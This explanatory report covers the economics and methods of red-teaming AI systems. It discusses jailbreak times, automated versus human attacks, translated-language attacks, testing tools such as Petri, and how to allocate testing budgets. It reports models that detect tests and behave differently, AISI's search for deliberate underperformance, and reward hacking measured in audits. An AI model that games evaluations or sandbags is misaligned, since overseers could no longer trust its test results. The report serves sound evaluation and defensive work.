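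Most of these trials measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be read directly from the model's calculations. A deployer often can't read it and has to estimate it by asking the same question many times. The researchers also tested this method, using 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The retailer could try something similar by using its 10,000 automated attempts to send 100 messages 100 times each. If fewer than ten of the messages ever failed, the retailer would need more repeats before it could fit the line.

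The forecasts also helped in choosing whether to have the attacks written by a cheap model that could write many queries or an expensive one that wrote better ones. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, and in 79% of those where the difference mattered most. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

The trials did not cover attackers who adapt, or users whose queries change over time, so this method shares the main weakness of the rule of three. It works best for the accidents and casual misuse that come with a large number of users. Jones and colleagues also point out that the total risk can be high even when each query carries little risk. If each query has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, 30,000 queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

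### How many hours newer safeguards withstand

Against an attacker who adapts, a more useful measure is how long a skilled person takes to get past a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer forbidden questions about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known weakness worked on it, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack. At the retailer's rate, the cost rose from $33 to at least $1,400.

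If an expert needs seven hours on average to find a weakness, λ in the discovery curve is 1/7. A two-hour test would then find the weakness only 25% of the time, and a ten-hour test 76% of the time. A couple of hours may have been enough to test the older safeguards, but finding nothing in the newer ones after two hours is weak evidence that they are secure.

However, one success per model is weak evidence. If both models had been equally hard to break and success came at a constant rate, the two times would still differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one pair out of 20. The better evidence of progress is that the known weakness was no longer enough. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours.

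The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The team later needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which suggests that strong protection has spread to at least one other area. Davies also found open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

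Buyers can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found little connection (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation). Resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives attackers' effort in dollars. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the cost of reliably breaking them differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000, which would pay for 70 expert hours at the retailer's rate. Somebody with a better idea might still break either model for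 less.

### Do people or software find more?

In the largest comparison so far, users succeeded more often with automation than by hand alone. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 Crucible users over 400 days, ending in March 2025. They counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases where they used automation and 47.6% of those where they worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often with only a handful of automated cases.

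It did so mainly by making more attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, compared with eight in manual ones. In one automated session, the first 613 attempts failed and the 614th worked, and few people would have continued that long by hand. When people succeeded by hand, they were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated sessions.

These figures can't show that automation caused the difference, because users chose their own methods. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled than those who can't, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. One user made more than a sixth of the attempts. Users also had little reason to automate challenges they could solve by hand in five minutes, so automation tended to be used on harder ones, which biases the comparison against it.

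The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers had to infer from timing and content which of 19,823 sessions were automated. They labelled 159 by hand and used rules, a statistical classifier and two AI models for the rest. One model classified 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible.

Of the 347 cases counted as automated, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed cases succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the purely automated ones. Mulla and colleagues still recommend combining the two methods, with people finding a promising approach and software trying variations, though their success rates don't directly support this. The mixed cases may have done worse because people turned to software after getting stuck, but it isn't possible to tell from the data.

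A fair unit for comparing people with software would be hard to find even in a controlled experiment. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that counting attempts makes software look inefficient because it can make so many so easily, while using the average human competitor makes people look weak because open contests attract many beginners. The most useful comparison for a buyer would probably be findings per dollar from a skilled team and from a good tool on the same system, which the Crucible study doesn't provide.

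Srivastava and colleagues, who work for the IT company Infosys, make a similar recommendation in a literature review. They advise organisations to rely mainly on automated testing and to save human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. They searched five databases for work published from 2022 to 2025 and kept 4,340 records. They did not search the preprint server arXiv, where much of this research first appears. Their advice is reasonable, but the review counts publications and terms and discusses selected papers rather than pooling measured results.

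### The harms that nobody put on the list

Every Crucible challenge had a known target, and the website confirmed each success automatically. Real red teams often don't know what they are looking for. Gaikwad argues that studies of this kind measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, and that software searching the list more thoroughly will not find harms missing from it. For those harms, λ in the discovery curve is zero.

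His example from another field is bank fraud. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation and human procedures, without breaking the mathematics.

To see whether AI tests have a similar gap, Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies in English. In the other five languages, it gave unsafe replies to 35 of 375 requests, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 800.

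Gaikwad acknowledges that the experiment has weaknesses. A small AI model graded the replies and no native speaker checked them, so some of the apparent failures may be errors of translation or grading. The experiment also gives only limited support to his argument for evaluators from outside the developers' own countries, because software did all the translating, attacking and grading, in about two hours on a laptop. A person still had to decide that Yoruba was worth trying, but automation then made the search cheap.

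Gaikwad accepts that it helps to add missing harms to the list after users report them, and cites the 79% success rate that other researchers had measured with translated attacks on GPT-4 in 2023. However, incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so harms to people whom the news rarely covers get onto the list late or not at all. Gaikwad says he would be proved wrong if an automated attacker with only the English list found local harms as often as local evaluators do.

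Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, also argue for keeping people involved. They point out that the field has no standard definition of a successful exercise, so someone has to judge whether an automated one succeeded. They also compare red-teaming to content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from websites, which companies also pushed to automate.

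### What the open tools automate

Anyone can use the main open-source tools without paying for a licence, though running the models costs money. They automate different parts of the work:

- PyRIT, from Microsoft, generates attack prompts systematically.
- garak works like a virus scanner. It runs a library of known probes against a model and uses automatic detectors to flag suspicious replies.
- Inspect, from AISI, is a general framework for running tests on models and scoring the results.
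- Petri, from Anthropic, automates whole conversations and their grading. It uses Inspect as its base.

Petri takes over more of a tester's job than the others. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025) explains that a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and one AI model, the auditor, plays it out with the model under test over many turns. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for traits such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 ready-made scenarios. Petri mainly tests for bad behaviour by the model itself, so it would not replace a search for ways to steal a customer's address.

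People still decide which harms to look for. In a 2026 study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, Anthropic researchers thought up situations where a failure would matter and wrote them as simulated deployments. They used a tool called Petri to run the simulations, which saved them the labour of holding the conversations themselves, and then did further work by hand.

### When automation pays for itself

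Suppose the retailer can set up automated testing for $30,000 and then pay $1,000 per run, which covers 10,000 attempts and grading by a model. A manual exercise costs $20,000 each time. Automation becomes cheaper overall on the second run, when the retailer has spent a total of $32,000 instead of $40,000. After ten runs, it has spent $40,000 instead of $200,000.

This is only a saving if both methods find the same failures, and there are at least three reasons why they may not.

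**The grader makes mistakes.** Suppose 1% of the 10,000 replies are failures and the grader correctly judges 89% of the failures and 89% of the harmless replies, matching the detection accuracy in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming*. It catches 89 of the 100 failures and misses 11, but it also flags 1,089 harmless replies. Having people check all 1,178 flags at $4 each adds about $4,700, which brings the cost of a run to $5,700. Automation now pays for itself on the third run.

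The grader's errors may also change from one test to the next. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which modest changes to the style of harmful replies increased the share that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, deliberate manipulation made a grader pass every harmful reply. A new version of the retailer's assistant could seem safer just because it writes differently, so staff need to check the grader again after every update.

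**People find things that are not on the list.** After two runs, automation has saved the retailer $8,000. A single missed failure that costs more than that, such as one injured customer, would cancel the saving. But the retailer can use both methods. Twelve automated runs and one manual exercise would cost $62,000 in the first year, against $240,000 for twelve manual exercises. The manual exercise can look for new kinds of harm, which later automated runs can include. This works as long as the retailer spends some of the saving on human testing.

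**The model may detect the test.** A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users, so good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but in a few cases models detected the test and behaved differently. The search relied on models' written reasoning, so it could have missed deliberate underperformance that the reasoning didn't reveal.

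Models can also recognise manual tests, but automated scenarios may be especially easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's conversations passed for real ones, using a score called the realism win rate. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, the average was only 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use instructions, tools and code from real deployments.

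The greater realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so the unrealistic tests seem to have measured that behaviour, at least, about right. This may not hold for a model that has more to hide or is better at spotting tests. Later work by AISI, Anthropic and others, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, tripled the realism win rate by other means and substantially reduced how often models mentioned being tested. One of its methods puts the model inside real coding software with its normal instructions. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* reports that this method is now an add-on to Petri.

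Keeping tests realistic adds to the fixed cost, because somebody has to update the scenarios as the product and the model change. If the retailer spent $5,000 on this before every run after the first, automation at the original $1,000 per run would still pay back on the second run, when total spending would be $37,000 instead of $40,000. If the retailer had to rebuild everything for each model update and tested once per update, each automated run would cost $31,000, and automation would never pay back.

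## Choosing which systems to test, and how much

Few organisations can test every AI system they run as thoroughly as they would like. The heater retailer has its customer-service assistant and a tool that drafts its adverts. Suppose it also sells a heater with voice control. A tester who spends an hour on one of these can't spend it on the other two, so the managers need a way to compare them.

### What to find out about each system

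The comparison starts with an inventory, because nobody will test a system that isn't on the list. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, surveyed 455 security leaders and practitioners for its 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*, AI tools that staff had adopted without approval were behind 44% of confirmed AI security incidents, more than any other cause. Joe Brinkley, who directs security research at Cobalt, said ordinary inventories, which list servers and network addresses, miss these tools. An employee who pastes company data into a browser extension appears to be browsing normally. Companies with mature programmes look for unapproved plug-ins and for traffic to AI services. If the retailer finds that its call centre has been pasting complaints into a free chatbot, it can probably ban or replace the chatbot for less than it would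 cost to red-team it.

Managers then need to know how exposed each system is. Anyone on the internet can write to the retailer's assistant, but only a few marketing staff use the advert tool. Exposure depends on ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's AI red team imitates both. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when somebody has worked to extract it.

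Permissions are what a system can read and do. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted text could output anything, including any private information it has. The retailer's assistant handles both untrusted text and private information, because it reads emails from strangers and can look up orders, whereas the advert tool handles neither.

The severity of harm depends more on how people use a model than on which model it is. Microsoft's team gives the example of a language model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another. The team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it, because starting from a list of attacks tends to produce findings with little connection to real risks. It also skips attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. For instance, a small model that can't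 decode a disguised instruction won't obey it, so testing for that attack would probably waste time.

Recent changes matter too, because they can introduce new failures and make earlier results less relevant.

Finally, managers should ask what they could do about a failure. The retailer can restrict the assistant's access to orders in an afternoon. The voice-controlled heaters are already in people's homes and run a small model with no internet connection, so fixing them would take a recall.

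### A rule for dividing the hours

These facts can go into a formula based on the discovery curve. Multiplying the team's chance of having found a failure after t hours, 1 − e^(−λt), by what the finding would be worth gives the benefit of the testing:

B(t) = Lr(1 − e^(−λt))

where:

- B(t) is the loss that t hours of testing can be expected to prevent.
- L is the expected loss from the failure if nobody looks for it, which is the chance that it exists and does harm, multiplied by the cost of the harm.
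- r is the chance that a finding leads to action that prevents the loss.

Exposure, permissions and severity go into L, as do recent changes, because they make it more likely that a failure exists. The possibility of a fix or withdrawal goes into r. The hourly rate λ depends on how hard the failure is to find and how good the team is at finding it.

The value of one more hour of testing on a system is the slope of this curve, Lrλe^(−λt). The organisation should spend each hour on the system where this value is highest. The value falls as a system is tested, so another system eventually has the highest value. The organisation should stop testing when the highest value has fallen to the cost of an hour.

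Suppose the retailer has 100 expert hours for its three systems, and each system has one important failure. All the inputs are invented.

| System | L | r | λ | Value of first hour | Hours | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the assistant | $400,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | $4,000 | 73 | $153,000 |
| B, the advert tool | $60,000 | 0.9 | 0.05 | $2,700 | 21 | $35,000 |
| C, the heater | $2 million | 0.05 | 0.01 | $1,000 | 6 | $6,000 |

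The first 20 hours all go to the assistant, by which point the value of another hour there has dropped from $4,000 to $2,700. The next hours are split between the assistant and the advert tool. After about 89 hours in total, another hour on either is worth $1,000, and some of the remaining time goes to the heater. When all 100 hours have been used, another hour on any of the three would be worth about $940.

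This division prevents an expected loss of about $194,000, compared with $169,000 if each system got a third of the hours. The heater could cause by far the largest loss but gets the least testing, because a finding would almost never lead to a fix. Even unlimited testing of the heater could prevent a loss of only $100,000 (L times r).

If the retailer had built the heater so that voice control could be turned off remotely, r would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and the first hour of testing the heater would be worth $10,000. The heater would take about 97 of the 100 hours, the assistant three and the advert tool none. The same 100 hours would then prevent an expected loss of about $633,000, which is about $438,000 more than without the switch. If an organisation can't fix or withdraw its most dangerous system, it should probably spend money on making that possible before it hires more testers.

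### When to stop

Testers cost the retailer $200 an hour, and another hour of testing is still worth $940 when the budget runs out, so the managers have good reason to ask for a larger budget. With the original heater, which has no switch, the value of another hour falls to $200 after 150 hours on the assistant, 52 on the advert tool and 161 on the heater, a total of 363 hours costing about $72,600. A ranking of systems that suits one budget may be wrong for another. The heater got 6% of the small budget but would get the largest share of the larger one. Its failure is slow to find, so the value of each further hour falls slowly, and the heater is still worth testing when more hours on the other two systems would add little.

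The rule accounts for hours but not the fixed cost of preparing a test. With only 100 hours, dropping the heater and giving its six hours to the other systems would reduce the loss prevented by less than $500, so it would be foolish to build a test environment for the heater. With no limit on hours, testing the heater would bring a net benefit of about $48,000, enough to cover the $40,000 of preparation in the retailer's earlier budget. The net benefit of testing the advert tool would fall slightly short of $40,000.

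The plan this rule produces should change as results come in. Suppose L for the assistant is $400,000 because there is a 50% chance that it has a failure costing $800,000. If 73 hours of testing turn up nothing, that chance falls to 19%, and another hour is worth about $1,500. The figure in the plan was only $940 because it averaged in the cases where the team would already have found the failure and could stop looking. So a team should move on if it finds the failure early, and should often test for longer than planned if it finds nothing. This holds only if the team's estimate of λ is about right, since a team that doesn't know how to look for the failure will also find nothing.

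### How guessed inputs mislead

No organisation knows these inputs precisely, and small errors can greatly change how the hours should be divided. If r for the original heater is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the heater should get 35 hours instead of six. Doubling L would have the same effect, and few people could say confidently whether a rare accident would cost $2 million or $4 million.

Small errors do much less damage to the result. If r is actually 0.10 and the retailer keeps the old division, it prevents only 6% less loss than it could have. A tenfold error is much more serious. If the managers overlook the remote switch and assume r is 0.05 when it is 0.5, their division prevents a loss of $250,000 instead of $633,000. They should therefore aim to get each input roughly right, and have little to gain from arguing over whether a loss would be $400,000 or $500,000.

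The easiest input to check is probably r, because an organisation can look up what happened to its last 20 findings. L is the hardest, since the worst losses are usually ones the organisation has never had. Managers could try a low and a high value for L and see whether the order of the systems changes. If it does, they may learn more from a few hours of testing on each system than from discussing the estimates further.

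### When testing is worth buying at all

Security specialists have long argued over the value of penetration testing, which is the practice most similar to red-teaming among those with an economic theory. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, Schneier rejects both the view that it is essential and the view that it is a waste of money.

An organisation can also skip testing and wait for attackers to find the weak points. Böhme and Moore (2010) explain why it can be rational to let some attacks succeed. A defender who doesn't know which part of a system is weakest would have to pay to protect all of it in advance, and it may be cheaper to wait for the first attack and strengthen the part it hits. Waiting makes sense for the advert tool, where the loss is small and the fix is quick, but not for the heater, where the first failure might burn down a house.

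In a model of this kind, the defender pays for a penetration test to find the weakest part before an attacker does, and can then spend money there instead of on parts that were already strong enough. Adding such tests to the model almost always increases the security gained per dollar. A test therefore has little value to a defender who already knows the weakest part, or whose spending will not depend on the result.

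The model also implies that a defender who starts testing should continue until the system is secure. This rule is hard to apply to AI. Geer and Harthorne point out in *Penetration Testing* that proving a system secure would require a complete list of its possible weaknesses. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so it is more practical to compare the value of another hour of testing with its cost.

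### Simpler ways to choose

Many organisations will not want to estimate L, r and λ for every system, and there are easier methods.

The simplest method is to sort systems into risk tiers and give each tier a fixed amount of testing. Close to half of the teams in Cobalt's survey wanted something similar, with human experts testing the most important systems and automation covering the rest. Tiers are easy to explain and hard to dispute, but they usually reflect only the severity of harm. If the retailer ranked its systems by L and gave 60 hours to the original heater, 30 to the assistant and 10 to the advert tool, it would prevent a loss of $157,000, which is less than an equal split would prevent. If the heater had its remote switch, the same tiers would prevent a loss of $563,000, only 11% below the best possible result. Tiers therefore work well when findings on every system have a similar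 chance of leading to action. A manager can easily improve them by asking whether anyone could fix or withdraw the systems in the top tier.

Developers more often use capability thresholds. They decide in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as giving expert help with a cyberattack, they will test it harder and protect it better. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest a version for agents, where extra oversight begins when an agent can write to disk, change system settings or create other agents. A deployer could use this version without measuring anything, because it decides which permissions the agent gets. A threshold based on a model's general ability is less useful to deployers because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, even a system that is far from the most advanced can do harm.

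The third method is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each system goes into a cell, and the cell's colour gives the system's priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because choosing a category requires subjective judgement.

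A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix counts a yearly chance of 10% or more as likely, and a loss of $100,000 or more as severe. A system with a 9% chance of a $5 million loss is rated unlikely and severe, which gives it medium priority. A system with an 11% chance of a $110,000 loss is rated likely and severe, which gives it high priority. Yet the first system's expected yearly loss is $450,000, about 37 times the second system's $12,100.

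Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to poorer decisions than choosing at random. Many AI systems probably fit this pattern, since chatbots give rude answers far more often than dangerous ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes growing support for Cox's criticism among scientists, engineers and managers, but matrices remain popular because they are simple and need little data.

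Another fault of using a matrix to divide up a testing budget is that it leaves out how quickly testers can find a failure and whether anyone will act on it. Cox argued that managers can't allocate resources effectively based on its categories. A manager who likes the matrix could keep it for discussion, write rough dollar figures in the cells and note who would fix each problem. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up for planning red-team exercises can help with that discussion.

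### How often findings lead to action

Cobalt's figures, which come from its survey and five years of its penetration tests, give some idea of L and r for real AI systems. About one in three findings in tests of AI systems were rated high-risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems. That is 2.7 times the rate, and the gap had held for two years.

Companies had resolved only 38.4% of the serious findings from AI tests. That rate had nearly doubled in a year but was still the lowest for any kind of system that Cobalt tracks. Help Net Security gives three reasons: few staff understand both security and AI, many fixes depend on the company that supplies the model, and most AI projects are too new to have established security processes.

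The low rate of fixes in AI systems considerably weakens the case for testing them first. Suppose an hour of testing produces the same number of findings on any system, and companies fix 75% of serious findings in their ordinary web applications. The 75% is invented, though Cobalt reports that companies resolve most serious findings in those applications. An hour on an AI system would then lead to about 1.4 times as many fixes to serious findings as an hour on a web application. If companies also fixed 75% of serious findings in AI systems, the ratio would be 2.7, and each hour of AI testing would lead to nearly twice as many of these fixes as it does now.

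Delay also reduces r. The best companies in Cobalt's data closed a high-risk finding in about ten days, while the slowest took an average of 249. If harm is equally likely on every day of the year, a fix after ten days prevents 97% of that year's expected loss, and a fix after 249 days prevents 32%.

Managers may not know how slow their organisation is. More than half of the leaders in the survey said that their company consistently met its deadlines for fixing problems, but only about one in seven of the practitioners who did the work agreed. Anyone estimating r should therefore ask the engineers. Brinkley attributes part of the gap to long lists of alerts about flaws that nobody has shown to be exploitable. According to Cobalt, companies that concentrate on verified flaws are 4.5 times as likely to meet their deadlines. This doesn't show that concentrating on verified flaws helps companies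 meet deadlines, because well-run companies probably do both.

Cobalt sells testing, so it benefits when companies believe that AI systems are unusually dangerous and that automated tools are not enough. It recommends human-led testing for every AI application, which would be poor advice for the retailer's advert tool if preparation were expensive. Its data cover only companies that paid for a test. The low rate of fixes is more believable than the recommendation, because it reflects badly on Cobalt's own customers.

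For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red-teaming for generative AI or closely related tasks, including testers at technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. They blame many of the problems with red-teaming on organisational resistance, inertia and what they call "mediocracy". Red-teamers from vulnerable groups were marginalised, and harms to vulnerable users often became visible only after a product was in use.

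Ren and colleagues also draw on earlier research into company ethics teams. It found that launch deadlines push ethical concerns aside and that reorganisations break up the working relationships people need to get a problem fixed. Raising a concern can also become a personal risk for an employee. When the results of such work are hard to measure, organisations may focus on following a process, and red-teaming can become a formality. In terms of the rule, r then falls towards zero while the organisation keeps spending hours on red-teaming.

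These interviews can't show how common the problems are. The participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and the researchers found many of them through social networks and personal referrals. But the study gives reasons for a low r that a database of findings would not reveal. A funder could ask which manager will receive the findings and what that manager has the power to delay.

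At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. This separation lets testers move on to the next product, but it also makes r depend on the product teams, who also have products to launch.

### The model or the whole system

A red team can test a model by itself or the complete product that contains it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend paying attention to the whole product, based on more than 80 operations that covered over 100 products by October 2024. In one operation, the team examined a service that used AI to process video. Testing only the AI model would not have found the service's weakness, an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have let an attacker's file reach internal systems. The engineers updated the software and isolated it from the network.

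The same team found that simple, handmade attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, which need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. Real attackers also tend to use simple methods. Some of the team's most effective attacks combined several small weaknesses in different parts of a product. A buyer with few testing hours should therefore probably start with simple attacks on the complete product, where λ is likely to be highest.

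Testing the model alone is still useful. Microsoft's team found one model that was much easier to jailbreak through images than through text, and a weakness like that could affect every product that uses the model and accepts images. For the developer, L is the sum of the losses across all those products, and r is higher because the developer can retrain the model.

A deployer can usually do little about a flaw in a rented model except report it and wait, but it controls the filters, permissions and connections around the model. If a retailer has a 10% chance of getting a flaw fixed in the model and an 80% chance in its own software, an hour spent testing the software is worth eight times as much as an hour spent testing the model, other things being equal. Deployers should therefore leave most of the model testing to developers and concentrate on what they have added. They still need to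 test how the two work together, because a weakness in the model may be harmless until someone connects the model to customers' addresses.

Microsoft's lessons come from one large company's experience with its own models and red team, not from measured comparisons of different ways to spend the same budget. A small deployer can learn from how the team chose its targets but will not have a comparable staff to test them.

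### During training or before release

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to begin before anyone builds the system. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, with different questions for each. At inception, a red team might ask what the system must never do. During design, it might ask how users could come to rely on the system too much, and whether staff will be able to monitor it. Answering these questions takes hours of discussion and doesn't require a test environment.

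Early findings are easier to act on, because changing a plan costs less than changing a finished product. The designers of the retailer's heater could have added a remote switch cheaply, and no later test could make up for its absence. But early findings can go out of date, because a model changes throughout its training and a failure that testers find halfway through may disappear without anyone fixing it.

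Suppose a finding made during training has an 80% chance of leading to a change, but only half of the failures found then would have lasted until release. The finding then prevents a loss 40% of the time. A failure found just before release will certainly reach users unless someone fixes it, but with the launch date set, the finding may also have only a 40% chance of leading to action. With these invented figures, the two findings are worth the same. Early testing is better for design problems, which tend to last until release, while late testing is better for the details of how a model answers, because these change with each version.

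Developers can alternate between red-teaming a system and fixing it. Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer this way, and its team thinks repeated cycles make attacks more expensive than a single round would. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Fixes can also introduce new problems, which later cycles can find.

Ren and colleagues likewise recommend red-teaming throughout development, along with research on the people who will use the product. They also found that some harms appear only after release, so an organisation should keep part of its budget for that period. The retailer, for example, could read real complaints each month and use them to decide what to test.

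### Priorities for the field as a whole

Funders and governments face the same problem on a larger scale when they choose between projects that might help many organisations. It is hard to predict how many hours a project will take or what it will find. Gekker and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular, asked experts to rank such projects in AI security.

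They began with five interviews, which helped them list 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take. For each project, two researchers counted the existing efforts large enough to make substantial progress on it.

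The researchers converted the importance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and averaged them. They then calculated:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term divides the credit for solving a problem equally among the existing efforts and the new one. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth is credited with a quarter of the value. This plays a similar role to the falling value of extra hours in the rule for testing. In practice, though, the fourth group might add almost nothing, or it might succeed where the others had failed.

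Writing specifications for top-tier security red-teaming ranked second in the published list of the most cost-effective projects, with a score of 1.27. A public collection of security guidance ranked first, with 2.29. A project to develop methods for auditing AI companies and systems had a higher raw score than the red-teaming project, at 1.74, but the researchers put it only in the list of the most important projects.

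The red-teaming specifications scored 18 for importance, while every project in the top ten scored at least 33. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first with 47. The specifications did well on cost-effectiveness because they seemed cheap and few others were working on them. The cost-effectiveness formula divides importance by a figure that works out to about 14 for the specifications and 260 for the deterrence strategy. The strategy scored 2.6 times as high on importance, but its divisor was about 18 times as large.

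These specifications concern attacks on AI companies themselves, by people who want to steal models or sabotage important work. They would not help the retailer test its assistant for bad advice. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial red teams can generally imitate persistent criminal groups and some of the more capable institutions, but that no commercial service can fully imitate a well-resourced state. The specifications would set out:

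- The expertise, time and budget that a red team needs for each level of adversary, stated in person-years instead of vague terms.
- What the team may do, including deceiving staff, running malicious code and testing physical security, and when it may work without the security team's knowledge.
- The advantages it starts with. To imitate a state, it might receive an insider's password, access to the network and detailed knowledge of the systems.
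- Deadlines for fixes, such as two weeks for urgent problems and four for high-priority ones, followed by retests.
- How to choose and reward teams so that they gain from looking thoroughly.

The deadlines and retests may be the most useful part for organisations that will never face a hostile state. They are meant to raise r, and any buyer could write them into a contract. Someone would also have to enforce them, and Gekker and colleagues leave that to company policy or regulation.

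The ranking is fragile. With 14 people scoring, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by more than six points, a third of the specifications' total. The experts disagreed more about the importance of the specifications than about any of the other 19 projects with published scores. The count of existing efforts also missed private work, and red-teaming at AI companies is often private. If the researchers counted no existing efforts but there was one, the specifications' score would halve to 0.64, and they would drop from third to sixth by raw score.

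Three of the authors also have a commercial interest, because they work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Two of them are founders who own part of the company. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses these ties and acknowledges that several recommendations, including the red-teaming specifications, could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured the company. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it can't remove the influence of the people who chose the experts and wrote the first list.

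A funder could still reasonably pay for a first draft of the specifications despite some experts' scepticism, because the project they scored was cheap. The scores are much weaker support for a large red-teaming programme, which the experts did not score. For funders interested in such a programme, the auditing project is also worth considering, as it did well on both measures. It includes government-led red-teaming of leading AI companies, where testers could use intelligence about real adversaries that commercial teams don't have.

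## Who can do the work: skills, shortage and training

There is still no agreed list of the skills that AI red-teaming requires. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on how people might abuse AI, listed as open questions which skills a person needs to undermine an AI system and how those skills are distributed. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) suggested that AI red-teaming could grow out of cybersecurity red-teaming but would need new kinds of expertise. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the industry that checks whether AI systems can be trusted, says it is unclear exactly what combination of skills assurance work requires.

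### The skills an exercise needs

An exercise like the heater retailer's needs at least six skills, and beginners can help with some much sooner than with others.

| Skill | What it adds | What a beginner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Ways to reach data or tools that should be closed to outsiders | Run a standard tool and save the results |
| Machine learning | Automated attempts, checks on graders, explanations of why a model fails | Run attempts that someone else has prepared |
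| Subject knowledge (biology, medicine, law) | Judgement of whether an answer is dangerous | Very little without an expert |
| Languages and local knowledge | Harms that outsiders would not think of | A great deal, if they grew up with the language |
| Experiment design | Fair comparisons and large enough samples | Follow a written test plan |
| Report writing | Findings that an engineer can reproduce and fix | Keep the log and repeat each failure |

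People with several of these skills are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that in a pool of 10,000 technical workers, 5% can test computer security, 5% understand machine learning well and 2% know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer. If the skills were unrelated, 25 people would have the first two, and probably nobody would have all three. An employer hiring a separate specialist for each skill could choose from 500, 500 and 200 people. In practice, skills overlap. Security and machine learning both involve programming, so that pair is probably easier to find than either one combined with biology. A team of specialists also needs someone who understands each field well enough to design a joint experiment, and this may be the hardest post to fill.

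In-house teams seem to be weakest in subject and local knowledge. Four Microsoft researchers argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) that employees who red-team are likely to understand how models work but may have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, because their employers don't reward it. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the departments that deal with harmful content online.

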